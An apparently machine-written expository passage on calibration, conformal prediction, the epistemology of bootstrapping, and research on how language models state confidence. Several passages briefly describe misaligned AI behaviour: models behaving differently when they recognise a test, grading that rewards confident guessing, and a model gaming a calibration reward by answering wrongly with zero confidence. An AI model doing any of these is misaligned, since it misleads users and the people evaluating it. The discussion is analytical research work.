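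A forecaster can have a good calibration record without using any meteorology, so the record is not enough to show that she understands the subject. Her forecasts may also have hardly any resolution. To achieve calibration this way, she needs to learn each outcome before making the next forecast, but an AI system that answers thousands of users usually gets no feedback on which of its answers were right.

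### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee after a fixed number of checked cases, with no need to wait for the long run. Instead of a confidence in one answer, it produces a list of answers that will contain the right one with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the steps are:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits a question, such as 1 minus the model's confidence in that answer.
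2. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in building the model, and calculate the score of each correct answer.
3. Put the 99 scores in order from lowest to highest, and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new question, list every possible answer with a score no higher than the cut-off.

The guarantee follows from counting. The correct answer to the new question also has a score, so there are 100 scores. If the new question is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. The list contains the correct answer if that rank is from 1st to 90th, which has a probability of 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability.

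Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so that the list includes every answer to which the model gives a confidence of at least 0.3. For the user's two drugs, the model gives 0.55 to "safe", 0.35 to "safe with monitoring" and 0.10 to "dangerous", so her list contains the first two answers.

The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor model will give long lists that rule out very little. But the 90% is an average over all questions, so the same objection applies to it as to the original record. The lists might contain the right answer for 60% of medical questions and 93% of the others, which averages about 90% if one question in ten is medical. The tester could run the procedure on 99 medical questions alone, but she would have to decide how narrow the group should be and find enough cases.

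The 90% figure is also an average over the sets of 99 questions the tester might have drawn. Any one set may be a little too easy or too hard, so the share of future lists that contain the right answer will often differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

### Whether exchangeability is a foundation

The counting argument assumes that the 100 cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of what we observe. Multicalibration usually relies on the stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from an unchanging population.

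This assumption links past cases to the next one, and Hume thought no argument could justify such a link. The 99 scores alone cannot justify it, since they all come from the past. Lewis might say that the assumption now serves as the certain starting point.

The assumption need not be certain or even exactly true, though, because a small departure from exchangeability weakens the guarantee only to a limited extent. Suppose 95% of future questions come from the same population as the test questions, and the other 5% are of a new kind on which the lists always fail. The lists will still contain the right answer at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% of the time.

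The assumption that cases are exchangeable is not a foundation, because other beliefs can support it or count against it. If a tester shuffles 100 questions and sets one aside, the shuffling makes that question exchangeable with the other 99, and she needs only fallible reasons to trust the shuffle. If the scores rise steadily over a month, she has evidence that the cases are not exchangeable.

The foundationalist can reply, as with the researcher who counted mutant bacteria, that the 5% must be based on something and that someone had to observe how the questions were collected. Those observations can be fallible here too.

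Exchangeability is also too weak an assumption to answer Hume. The person who treated all 2,048 sequences of right and wrong answers as equally probable also treated the answers as exchangeable, since reordering a sequence didn't change its probability. Yet she learned nothing about the eleventh answer from ten right ones. The conformal guarantee is consistent with this because it applies to the whole procedure before anyone has seen the scores. If the tester later learns that her 99 questions happened to be unusually easy, 90% is no longer the right credence for her next list.

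### When the questions or the model change

A system's record can become misleading even if the system stays the same, because people may use it on different cases from those they tested it on. This difference is called *distribution shift*. Suppose a system is right in 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but in only 60% of the medical ones. If medical questions rise from 10% to 50% of those answers, its success rate at that confidence level falls to about 77%.

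If the system's stated confidence were 60% for medical answers and 93% for the others, a change in the mix would not affect its calibration, as long as its success rate in each group stayed the same. This is a good practical reason to check calibration by group. But checking by group does not help when the success rate within a group changes, for example because users begin to ask about a drug approved after the model's training, or to describe their symptoms in long, confused messages when the testers used short exam questions.

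A process can also be more reliable at one time than at another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as Frise's "temporality problem". Weather forecasts are better now than twenty years ago, so a reliabilist has to say which years count when she judges a belief based on today's forecast. The question arises much sooner with AI systems, because developers may replace a model within weeks or months. Bentegeac and colleagues published their tests of 2024 models in 2025. A user of a newer model can't assume that it has the same calibration, even if it has the same name. Even an improvement in accuracy would change what a stated confidence of 90% means if the model kept giving that figure to the same kinds of answer.

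Some models can also recognise when they are being tested. If they behave differently when they do, the test cases will not be exchangeable with later use, even if the questions are a random sample of real ones.

When a new model has no record yet, the user can treat its predecessors as the reference class. Suppose that when the last four models stated 90% confidence, they were right 84%, 88%, 91% and 89% of the time. If the new model is exchangeable with those four, the chance that it will do worse than all of them is one in five. But if the developer has just changed how its models learn to state their confidence, the user has a reason to doubt that the new model is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and four models are too few to test whether it is.

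## What a system can learn about its own reliability

A developer whose new model has no track record could ask the model to mark its own answers, which would be much cheaper than having people check them. But the developer may learn nothing from those marks, because of a problem that the American philosopher Jonathan Vogel raised in 2000 with a story about a driver and her fuel gauge.

### The driver who tests her gauge by reading it

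Roxanne's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked whether it is. On Monday she sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right on Monday. She does the same every day, and on Saturday she concludes that the gauge is reliable because it has been right every time.

Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but a reliabilist will find it hard to say which step was wrong. As Beddor explains, her eyesight is reliable, so her beliefs about the dial seem justified. The gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank seem justified too, and induction is usually a reliable way to generalise. Goldman's condition about defeaters doesn't obviously help, because she has no evidence against the gauge. Blaming the induction is not enough either. In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum supposes that Roxanne already knows the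 gauge is either always right or always wrong. She could then "establish" that it is always right from a single reading, without any induction.

Probabilities make the fault easier to see. Let G be the claim that the gauge works, and A the claim that its reading agrees with what Roxanne believes about the tank. She gets her belief from the reading, so A is certain whether or not the gauge works. The rule for updating therefore gives

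P(G | A) / P(not-G | A) = P(G) / P(not-G) × 1 / 1.

The agreement was guaranteed, so it leaves the odds exactly as they were.

Suppose a working gauge is always right and a broken one shows "full" or "not full" at random. Roxanne's brother uses and refills the car, so each morning the tank is equally likely to be full or not, and a working gauge and a broken one are equally likely to produce any given pattern of readings. Roxanne starts with a credence of 0.8 that the gauge works. When it reads "full", her credence that the tank is full should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. After five readings, her credence that the gauge works should still be 0.8.

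If she had checked the tank with an accurate dipstick on all five days and found the gauge right each time, her credence should have risen to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵), or about 0.99. Her own procedure seems to give her the same 0.99 without any independent check, because she treats five beliefs that each warrant a credence of 0.9 as five observations. Unlike her procedure, the dipstick could also have shown that the gauge was broken.

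Titelbaum thinks the problem is this lack of risk. He calls an investigation "no-lose" if a person starts without justification for a claim, knows that nothing she finds will count against it, and knows that if the claim is true she will end up justified in believing it. He thinks no correct theory of justification allows such investigations, except in special cases such as memory loss.

In his own example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully if he has any, and to invent convincing ones if he has none. The jester is a ladies' man, so every story he tells is true. A theory on which true stories from an honest speaker justify belief might count the king as justified, even though he would have heard equally convincing stories if the jester had no conquests.

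Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because the process by which a person knows she is conscious also could not give any other result. Titelbaum replies that nobody can begin that process without already being justified in believing she is conscious, so it isn't a no-lose investigation in his sense.

### Easy knowledge

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory that lets a source justify beliefs before the person has justification for thinking the source reliable. Reliabilism and Pryor's dogmatism are both such theories.

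The obvious remedy is to require that a person know a source is reliable before she can know anything through it. *Frictional Coherentism* (Wright, 2011) quotes the philosopher Ernest Sosa on the dilemma this creates. If we accept the requirement, it is unclear how anyone could know that perception is reliable, since our evidence about perception ultimately comes from perception. If we reject it, we seem to allow bootstrapping. Accepting the requirement leads back to the problem of the criterion.

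*First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) describes another version of Cohen's problem, which doesn't involve a track record. Cohen's son wants a red table, and in the shop he worries that the one they are looking at may be white with red lights shining on it. His father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and therefore it can't be a white table under red lights. It seems a dogmatist must accept each step, but the argument gives the boy no reason to stop worrying.

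*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* assumes that red and white tables are equally common and that one light in three is red. Before the father looks, the probability that this is not a white table under a red light is 0.83. Once the table looks red, the probability falls to 0.75. This shows how bad his argument is, because the observation he offers the boy as proof makes the conclusion less likely.

The philosopher Martin Davies tries to explain why the argument nevertheless seems valid. He distinguishes deciding what to believe from settling a question. Someone who justifiably believes that the table is red should also accept what follows from that belief. But to settle whether the lights are deceptive, she has to treat that question as open, so she can't rely on how the table looks.

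McBride (2017), in *The Problem of Easy Knowledge*, finds this incomplete. The same reasoning can "show" that the father isn't a brain in a vat being deceived about the table. Davies has to treat the two arguments alike, although the one about the lights seems worse. McBride suggests it is worse because the father could have got other evidence, for example by looking at the lamps. On this view, relying on a source to confirm its own accuracy is most objectionable when an independent check is available.

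### Sources with no outside check

The American philosopher William Alston argued in the 1980s that our most basic sources have no such check. To find out whether perception is usually right, we have to compare what we perceive with the facts, and we learn the facts by perceiving them or by reading instruments. The same goes for memory and induction. He called an argument *epistemically circular* if its conclusion is not among its premises but a person has to rely on the conclusion's truth in order to accept the premises. (Descartes's use of clear perception to defend clear perception is a famous relative.)

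Alston did not think this makes such arguments worthless. If perception is in fact reliable, a person may be justified in believing the premises, and so the conclusion. But he recognised that a crystal-ball gazer could defend his ball in the same way, by checking each vision against the next. Someone who doesn't already know which sources are reliable therefore can't use the argument to find out.

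Alston's claim is strongest when it treats perception as one source. In practice, though, a person can check her sight by touch and her memory by an old diary. Because either check could show that she was wrong, agreement between the sources is evidence that they are reliable, unlike the agreement Roxanne found. This won't satisfy a sceptic who suspects all these sources, but it explains why ordinary people have better reason to trust their eyes than the gazer has to trust his crystal ball.

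### Ways to block bootstrapping

Some philosophers accept that we must trust a source before we use it but deny that we need evidence for that trust first. White's alternative to dogmatism (quoted in McBride 2017, *Interim Review*) is that we have justification by default for thinking our faculties reliable, unless we have reason to doubt them. Crispin Wright similarly argues that we have an unearned entitlement to trust. On either view, a person doesn't need bootstrapping to justify trusting her eyes. But White's default covers only a person's own faculties, so it doesn't help with a fuel gauge or a language model. Roxanne needs ordinary evidence that her gauge is reliable, and she could easily get some by finding out how often such gauges fail.

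Barnett thinks Roxanne goes wrong before she draws any conclusion about the gauge. He argues that a person may not rely on a questionable source about anything, including its own reliability, so Roxanne shouldn't even believe that the tank is full. This is plausible for gauges, but if it also applied to eyesight, we would again have to explain how anyone could start trusting perception.

The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg instead restricts what she may infer. Roughly, under his "No Feedback" rule, the intermediate conclusions a person draws from her evidence cannot support a further conclusion more strongly than the evidence itself does. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that a blanket ban on such reasoning is unwarranted, and that more modest restrictions are enough to protect reliabilism.

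Beddor explains Roxanne's mistake without a special rule. If she updates by conditionalising, her credence on Saturday that the gauge works must equal the credence she had on Sunday that it works *given those readings*. Her beliefs about the tank come entirely from the readings, so they can't further raise her credence that the gauge works, which stays at 0.8 in the example above. Beddor has already argued that conditionalising is the most reliable policy for someone with the most reliable starting credences, so a reliabilist can criticise Roxanne without adopting an internalist standard.

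This seems the best of the replies, but it creates a problem for anyone who also wants a theory of all-or-nothing belief. Suppose a person is justified in believing a claim when her credence in it should be above 0.85. Each day, Roxanne's credence that the gauge was right should be 0.9, so she is justified in believing it. But her credence that it was right on all five days should be only 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.81, so she is not justified in believing that, even though her five justified beliefs jointly entail it. Beddor's reply also doesn't explain where the 0.8 should come from. If she had started with an unjustified credence of 0.99, her readings would have left that unchanged too.

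Finally, one can accept some bootstrapping. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules it out leads to scepticism. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to accept it unsatisfactory. Titelbaum would rather give up something else, and suggests that a theory can avoid no-lose investigations only if it is sceptical, denies that justified beliefs justify what they entail, allows unearned trust, or holds that people can always tell when they lack justification. The last two options lean towards internalism, so a reliabilist who rejects scepticism may have to deny that justified beliefs justify what they entail. Beddor's treatment has this consequence when combined with a threshold for belief.

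### Learning that you are often wrong

Roxanne had no outside information about her gauge. The opposite problem arises when a person gets outside evidence that her own reasoning may be unreliable. *A Dilemma for Calibrationism* (Schoenfield 2015) discusses Adam Elga's example of a pilot flying to Hawaii who worries about running out of fuel. Her evidence settles whether she has enough, and she correctly calculates that she does. Then ground control warns her that at her altitude she may be suffering from hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning. Pilots with hypoxia reach the right conclusion from such calculations only 50% of the time.

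Many people think that her credence in having enough fuel should fall to 0.5. *Calibrationism* explains this by holding that a person's credence in her conclusion should equal the reliability she can reasonably expect of herself, estimated without using the reasoning that led to that conclusion.

Without that restriction, a cocky pilot could reply that there is enough fuel and that she concluded there was, so she must have calculated correctly this time. She would be using the result of her calculation to show that the calculation was sound, just as Roxanne did with her gauge.

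White discusses a comparison with thermometers that supports calibrationism. If a thermometer reads 53 degrees, and all we know is that it is right half the time, we should be 50% confident that the temperature is 53 degrees. Perhaps people should treat their own reasoning the same way when they learn how reliable it is.

As Schoenfield notes, the comparison requires that we have nothing but the reading to go on. Suppose that 90% of pilots on this route have enough fuel, and that an impaired calculation is right 60% of the time whichever answer is correct. If it comes out as "enough", the pilot's credence should be

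0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93,

not 0.6. A calibrationist can say that the relevant reliability is that of an "enough" result on this route, but then the pilot has to choose a reference class.

The warning may also be mistaken. If the pilot is 70% confident that she has hypoxia, and would otherwise be right 99% of the time, her expected reliability is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.99, or about 0.65. So even if we ignore how common it is to have enough fuel, the warning requires a credence of exactly 0.5 only if she is sure that its 50% figure applies to her.

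### What calibrationism gets wrong

Thomas Kelly and others object that calibrationism ignores some of the pilot's evidence. Her fuel figures support "enough", and the warning by itself doesn't favour either answer, so her total evidence still favours "enough" and her credence should be above 0.5. The calibrationist replies that a pilot who may have hypoxia is in no position to judge what her figures support.

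Schoenfield further objects that if the adjusted credence is a credence in whatever the person concluded, a good record would make almost any blunder rational. She has an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins after her morning coffee, for example. If she saw a coin land heads 100 times and concluded that the next toss would be tails, calibrationism would require her to be highly confident of tails.

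Now suppose the rule applies the adjusted credence to whatever the evidence really supports. In another of her examples, a parent is 80% confident that her child will win a dance competition, then learns that her confidence in her children is always 20 percentage points too high. She can work out that her evidence supports 60%. But a rule that subtracts 20 points from what the evidence supports would give her 40%, which is absurd. The thermometer comparison doesn't support this version either, since the 50% applies to the thermometer's reading, not to the actual temperature.

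Schoenfield is sympathetic to calibrationism and proposes to treat it as a rule for reasoning, not as an account of what the evidence supports. On this view, a pilot who lowers her credence and lands early is reasoning well, even if her figures showed that she had enough fuel. The two standards can conflict, but they have different uses. The pilot needs a rule she can follow in the cockpit, while someone reviewing the flight afterwards can ask what her figures showed.

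### A model that marks its own answers

A model that marks its own answers is in a slightly different position from Roxanne, because it may redo a sum and get a different result, so it isn't certain to approve everything. How much its approval is worth depends on how much more often it approves right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. The table compares three hypothetical markers, each of which approves 95% of the right answers.

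| Marker | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All approved | Share of approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 665 | 270 | 935 | 71% |
| A close relative | 665 | 240 | 905 | 73% |
| An unrelated checker | 665 | 60 | 725 | 92% |

The model's accuracy is 70%, but it appears to be 93.5% if the developer accepts the model's marks of its own answers. The model's approval of an answer should raise a user's credence that the answer is correct only from 0.70 to 0.71. A related model trained on much of the same data may make many of the same errors, so its approval adds little more. Approval from an unrelated checker is much better evidence because the checker usually rejects wrong answers. All these figures come from comparing the marks with the true answers, so the developer can't tell how good a marker is from its marks alone.

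Two of the medical studies described earlier show how misleading a model's own signs of reliability can be. On Kousar and colleagues' painkiller questions, anyone who judged GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy by its agreement with itself would have overestimated it by almost 40 percentage points. In Bentegeac and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's confidence ratings were roughly right and GPT-3.5's were far too high, but nobody could have told from the ratings alone which model to believe.

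### Correcting scores with outside data

A developer can avoid the circle by *recalibrating* the model, which means replacing its raw scores with success rates measured on questions whose answers people have settled independently. A simple method is to group those questions by raw score, find the share of right answers in each group, and report that share whenever the model later gives a score in the same range.

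Suppose the developer has 500 settled questions on which the model's raw score was above 95%, and the model got 350 of them right. The system would then show 70% instead of, say, 98% for new answers with raw scores in that range. With 500 questions, the 70% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Some mistakes in the answer key are tolerable if the developer knows roughly how many. But if a closely related model wrote the key, the two models may make the same mistakes, which would make the measured success rate too high.

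Bootstrapping can also return at the last step, when the developer tests the corrected figures. If she uses the same 500 questions, she will find that exactly 70% of the answers are right, because she took the 70% from those questions. That would happen even if the questions were unusually easy. She needs to test the correction on new questions, where it could fail.

Correcting the scores treats the model like a thermometer, because the 70% applies to whatever answer it gives. Schoenfield's objection about the coin therefore does not apply to the developer's claim, which is only that such answers are right 70% of the time, not that the model's reasoning supports them. But the objection does matter to a user who can check the reasoning. If she sees that the model has misread her dose, she should not be 70% confident in its answer.

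An answer may also come with the model's claim to have double-checked it. By itself this is like the cocky pilot's reply, but the developer can test whether such answers are right more often. If double-checked answers in that group were right 85% of the time on the settled questions, then 85% is a better figure for them than 70%. If they were right only 70% of the time, the claim gives the user no reason to change the figure.

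## How AI systems state confidence and how well it matches their accuracy

A developer who wants to recalibrate a model needs raw confidence scores. There are several ways to get these from a language model, and the choice makes a large difference. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on trivia questions using Llama 3 8B, a small open model that answered about 60% of them correctly.

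For each method they report the calibration error and the *AUROC*, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Only the order of the confidence levels matters, so a model can have an AUROC of 1 even if every level is far too high.

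### Where the number comes from

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording. This can be much lower than the probability that the model makes the same claim in any wording. For example, if a model would say that two drugs are safe together in 90% of its answers, spread evenly over 30 phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of only 0.03.

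In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability of the token "true" as the confidence. Because the model is grading itself, this method fails if the model gives "true" almost as high a probability for wrong answers as for right ones.

Both methods need access to token probabilities, which the makers of commercial models may not provide. But anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a number. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that after training on human feedback, a model's stated numbers can be more reliable than its token probabilities. However, the model writes the number the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may not depend on how likely the answer is to be true. Llama 3 mostly gave 8 or more on a scale from 0 to 10.

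A model's stated confidence also depends on the prompt. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine models on three sets of factual questions and found that including wrong options in the prompt cut calibration error by up to 90%. The same change raised accuracy by up to 460%, so calibration probably improved partly because the questions became easier.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. Grouping the answers by meaning avoids the problem of wording, but asking repeatedly takes many times more computation. The method also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.6-terra often did on the painkiller questions.

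Finally, researchers can use a model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text, to predict whether its answer is right. They train a small program, called a *probe*, to do this using questions with known answers. This method requires access to the internal states, and the signs of error that a probe learns from one set of questions may not hold for another.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
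|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's wording | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Probability of "true" when the model checks its answer | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Stated number | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Probe of internal states | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Stated number after training with a scoring rule | 0.023 | 0.859 |

The wording probabilities and the stated numbers have similar calibration errors, but the wording probabilities are much more useful. They tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so a developer could recalibrate them. The stated numbers have an AUROC not far above chance, and recalibration cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The methods in the last two rows have an advantage because Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained both on trivia questions with known answers.

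### Why guessing pays

Earlier neural networks were also overconfident, as Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017, but the way developers train and grade language models seems to make the problem worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the models to students who guess on hard exam questions because a blank answer earns nothing.

Suppose a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly can then expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Guessing has the higher expected score however small the chance of success, and adding "I'm only 30% sure" earns nothing extra. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several prominent benchmarks graded this way, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench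 (repairing software) and HLE (very hard questions written by experts).

Kalai and colleagues want the makers of existing benchmarks to change their scoring. *BAS* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that would remove the incentive to guess. The tester picks a threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 9 = −6 points by guessing. Answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above t.

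Grading cannot be the only cause of false answers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Rewarding guesses also doesn't have to make a model overconfident, since the model could guess and say that it is guessing. But if the reward depends only on the answer, the model has no incentive to state its confidence honestly.

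Many developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma et al., 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that this training itself causes overconfidence.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) supports them with results from two models trained in this way on mathematics problems, one with 7 billion adjustable parameters and one with 30 billion. Calibration error rose for both models on all four test sets. On mathematics, the larger model's accuracy improved from 75% to 83%, but its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, so its stated confidence became almost useless for spotting mistakes. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it got 5% right with a calibration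 error of 0.94, so its average stated confidence must have been about 99%.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot also seems to harm calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found this in six recent open-weight models, and the chat format made it worse. The models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. This extra confidence has no basis, because an answer is equally likely to be true whoever wrote it. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it improved calibration by up to 26%, with no retraining.

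### Rewarding accurate confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues made the reward depend on the stated confidence. A model that states confidence x in its answer earns log x if the answer is right and log (1 − x) if it is wrong. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. The Brier penalty for one answer is never more than 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty, so the researchers had to cap it.

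A proper scoring rule does not guarantee that training will find the honest policy, or that a model has enough information to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The training did work on the trivia questions, where calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. It also reduced calibration error in four other models, including Llama 3.1 8B (from 0.277 to 0.026) and the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B (from 0.533 to 0.148). The researchers did not test models with more than 9 billion parameters.

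A model rewarded only for calibration could get the full reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent this by fixing the answer first and training only the confidence. Finlay and colleagues instead keep a separate reward for right answers.

A model's stated confidence can refer to its chance of solving a problem or to the chance that one particular answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, its confidence should be 60%. Once it has an answer, its working may contain signs of whether that answer is right, so its confidence in the answer may differ from 60%. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that confidence in one answer and the chance of solving the problem also differ in practice.

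*CALIBER* therefore has the model state its confidence twice. Training compares the first figure, stated before the model starts reasoning, with the share of its attempts at the problem that succeed. It compares the second, stated after the model answers, with whether that particular answer was right. The penalty in both cases is the squared error. On 1,000 mathematics problems, the second figure had a calibration error of 0.028 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.022 for the larger one. Both models had an AUROC of about 0.8 and accuracy within two percentage points of what ordinary training achieved.

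A rival method that asks for confidence only before the reasoning had a similarly low calibration error on the larger model, 0.023, but its AUROC was only 0.51 because it gave nearly the same confidence to every problem. Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose the best version of each model and to report its results, so the mathematics figures probably make all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

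### Matching the model's own uncertainty

Some researchers want a model's words to match its internal uncertainty, whether or not that uncertainty is a good guide to the truth. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this *faithful uncertainty* and contrasts it with matching the external world.

Researchers usually estimate a model's internal confidence in an answer from how often the model repeats it when asked the same question. If a model gives the same wrong dose 19 times out of 20, its estimated internal confidence in that dose is 95%, so stating "95%" would be faithful. If only 40% of the answers it repeats this consistently are right, stating "40%" would be calibrated but not faithful.

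*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Another model scored how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and 20 more answers were used to estimate the tested model's internal confidence in the claim. A response's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between these two values across its claims. A model's overall score gives equal weight to each level of internal confidence.

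Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They mostly sounded certain, however much their answers varied. A model that always sounds completely certain scores 0.5 on this measure. The best simple instructions raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62. But a model that always sounded half sure would score 0.75, so a high score doesn't prove that a model hedges when its internal confidence is low. The study's correlations between decisiveness and internal confidence across question sets are more informative. For 14 of the 16 models, they were close to zero, between −0.22 and 0.23.

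Methods aimed at accuracy can reduce faithfulness. On one set of trivia questions, two such methods cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. A third, which only rescales the model's probabilities, had small and mixed effects.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models directly for faithfulness. A model states its confidence in each sentence, then predicts how many of those figures will match its internal confidence. Of the model's more faithful attempts, the training gives most weight to those where this prediction was accurate. The training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83 on a revised version of the *MetaFaith* measure. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with instructions designed to make them faithful.

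But the trained Llama model was right only 41% of the time, against 78% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Brier score of its internal confidence was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%. The model had learned to report its internal confidence, but that confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were right. A user who wants to know whether two drugs are safe together needs calibration, so a faithful report of the model's internal confidence helps her only if that confidence is accurate.

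A model may also not have a single internal confidence to report. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied seven models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Three ways of estimating internal confidence gave conflicting results about how faithfully the same reasoning expressed it. However, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a calibrated confidence estimate was a better predictor of when a model would decline to answer than the question's difficulty was. So models may have something that works like a credence when they decide whether to answer, even if not every estimate measures it.

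### Tests of recent models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) put about 6,300 questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025, following a plan registered in advance. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, of which they got 59% right. On easier questions about science and short reading passages, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

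Psychologists have long known this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It can arise because confidence responds too little to difficulty. A model that states about 85% confidence on every question will look overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Similarly, if several models state similar confidence, the least accurate will be the most overconfident, which may explain why *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (2026) found that poorly performing models are much more overconfident than good ones.

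Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. They give a model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and gives the probability that this guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34%, while the true probability was under 10%.

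Five models that their makers describe as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than six ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, stated 80% confidence on average but had a success rate of 53%. Its stated confidence hardly changed as difficulty increased, so its overconfidence grew almost as much as its success rate fell. The reasoning models' figures are among the best published for unadjusted stated confidence, but LifeEval is an unusual task because a model that has learned the life tables can calculate the correct confidence.

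ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a random guesser that states its true chance of being right.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how models answer questions when working as agents, found that two of the leading models of 2026 differed sharply in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for almost every answer. On questions with clean evidence, its 123 answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 83% were right. The sampling error is about three percentage points, too small to explain the gap. The figures were almost the same when the evidence was buried.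 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy can hide how extreme the worst errors are. Wu and colleagues' BAS score averages a model's points over all thresholds t, assuming that the model answers whenever its stated confidence s is at least t. A right answer scores s, and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence therefore loses 1.4 points, and one stated with 99.9% confidence loses 5.9.

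Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One states 90% confidence every time. The other states 80% for half of the questions and 99.9% for the rest, and gets 40 right in each half. Both have a calibration error of about 0.1, but the first has a BAS of 0.44 and the second only 0.05. Wu and colleagues found such differences in BAS between real models with similar calibration errors. Larger and more accurate models tended to score higher, but even frontier models were prone to severe overconfidence.

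Agents that carry out long tasks do badly on this measure. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) reports that stated confidence and confidence based on repeated sampling scored far below zero, because both were close to the maximum on failed runs.

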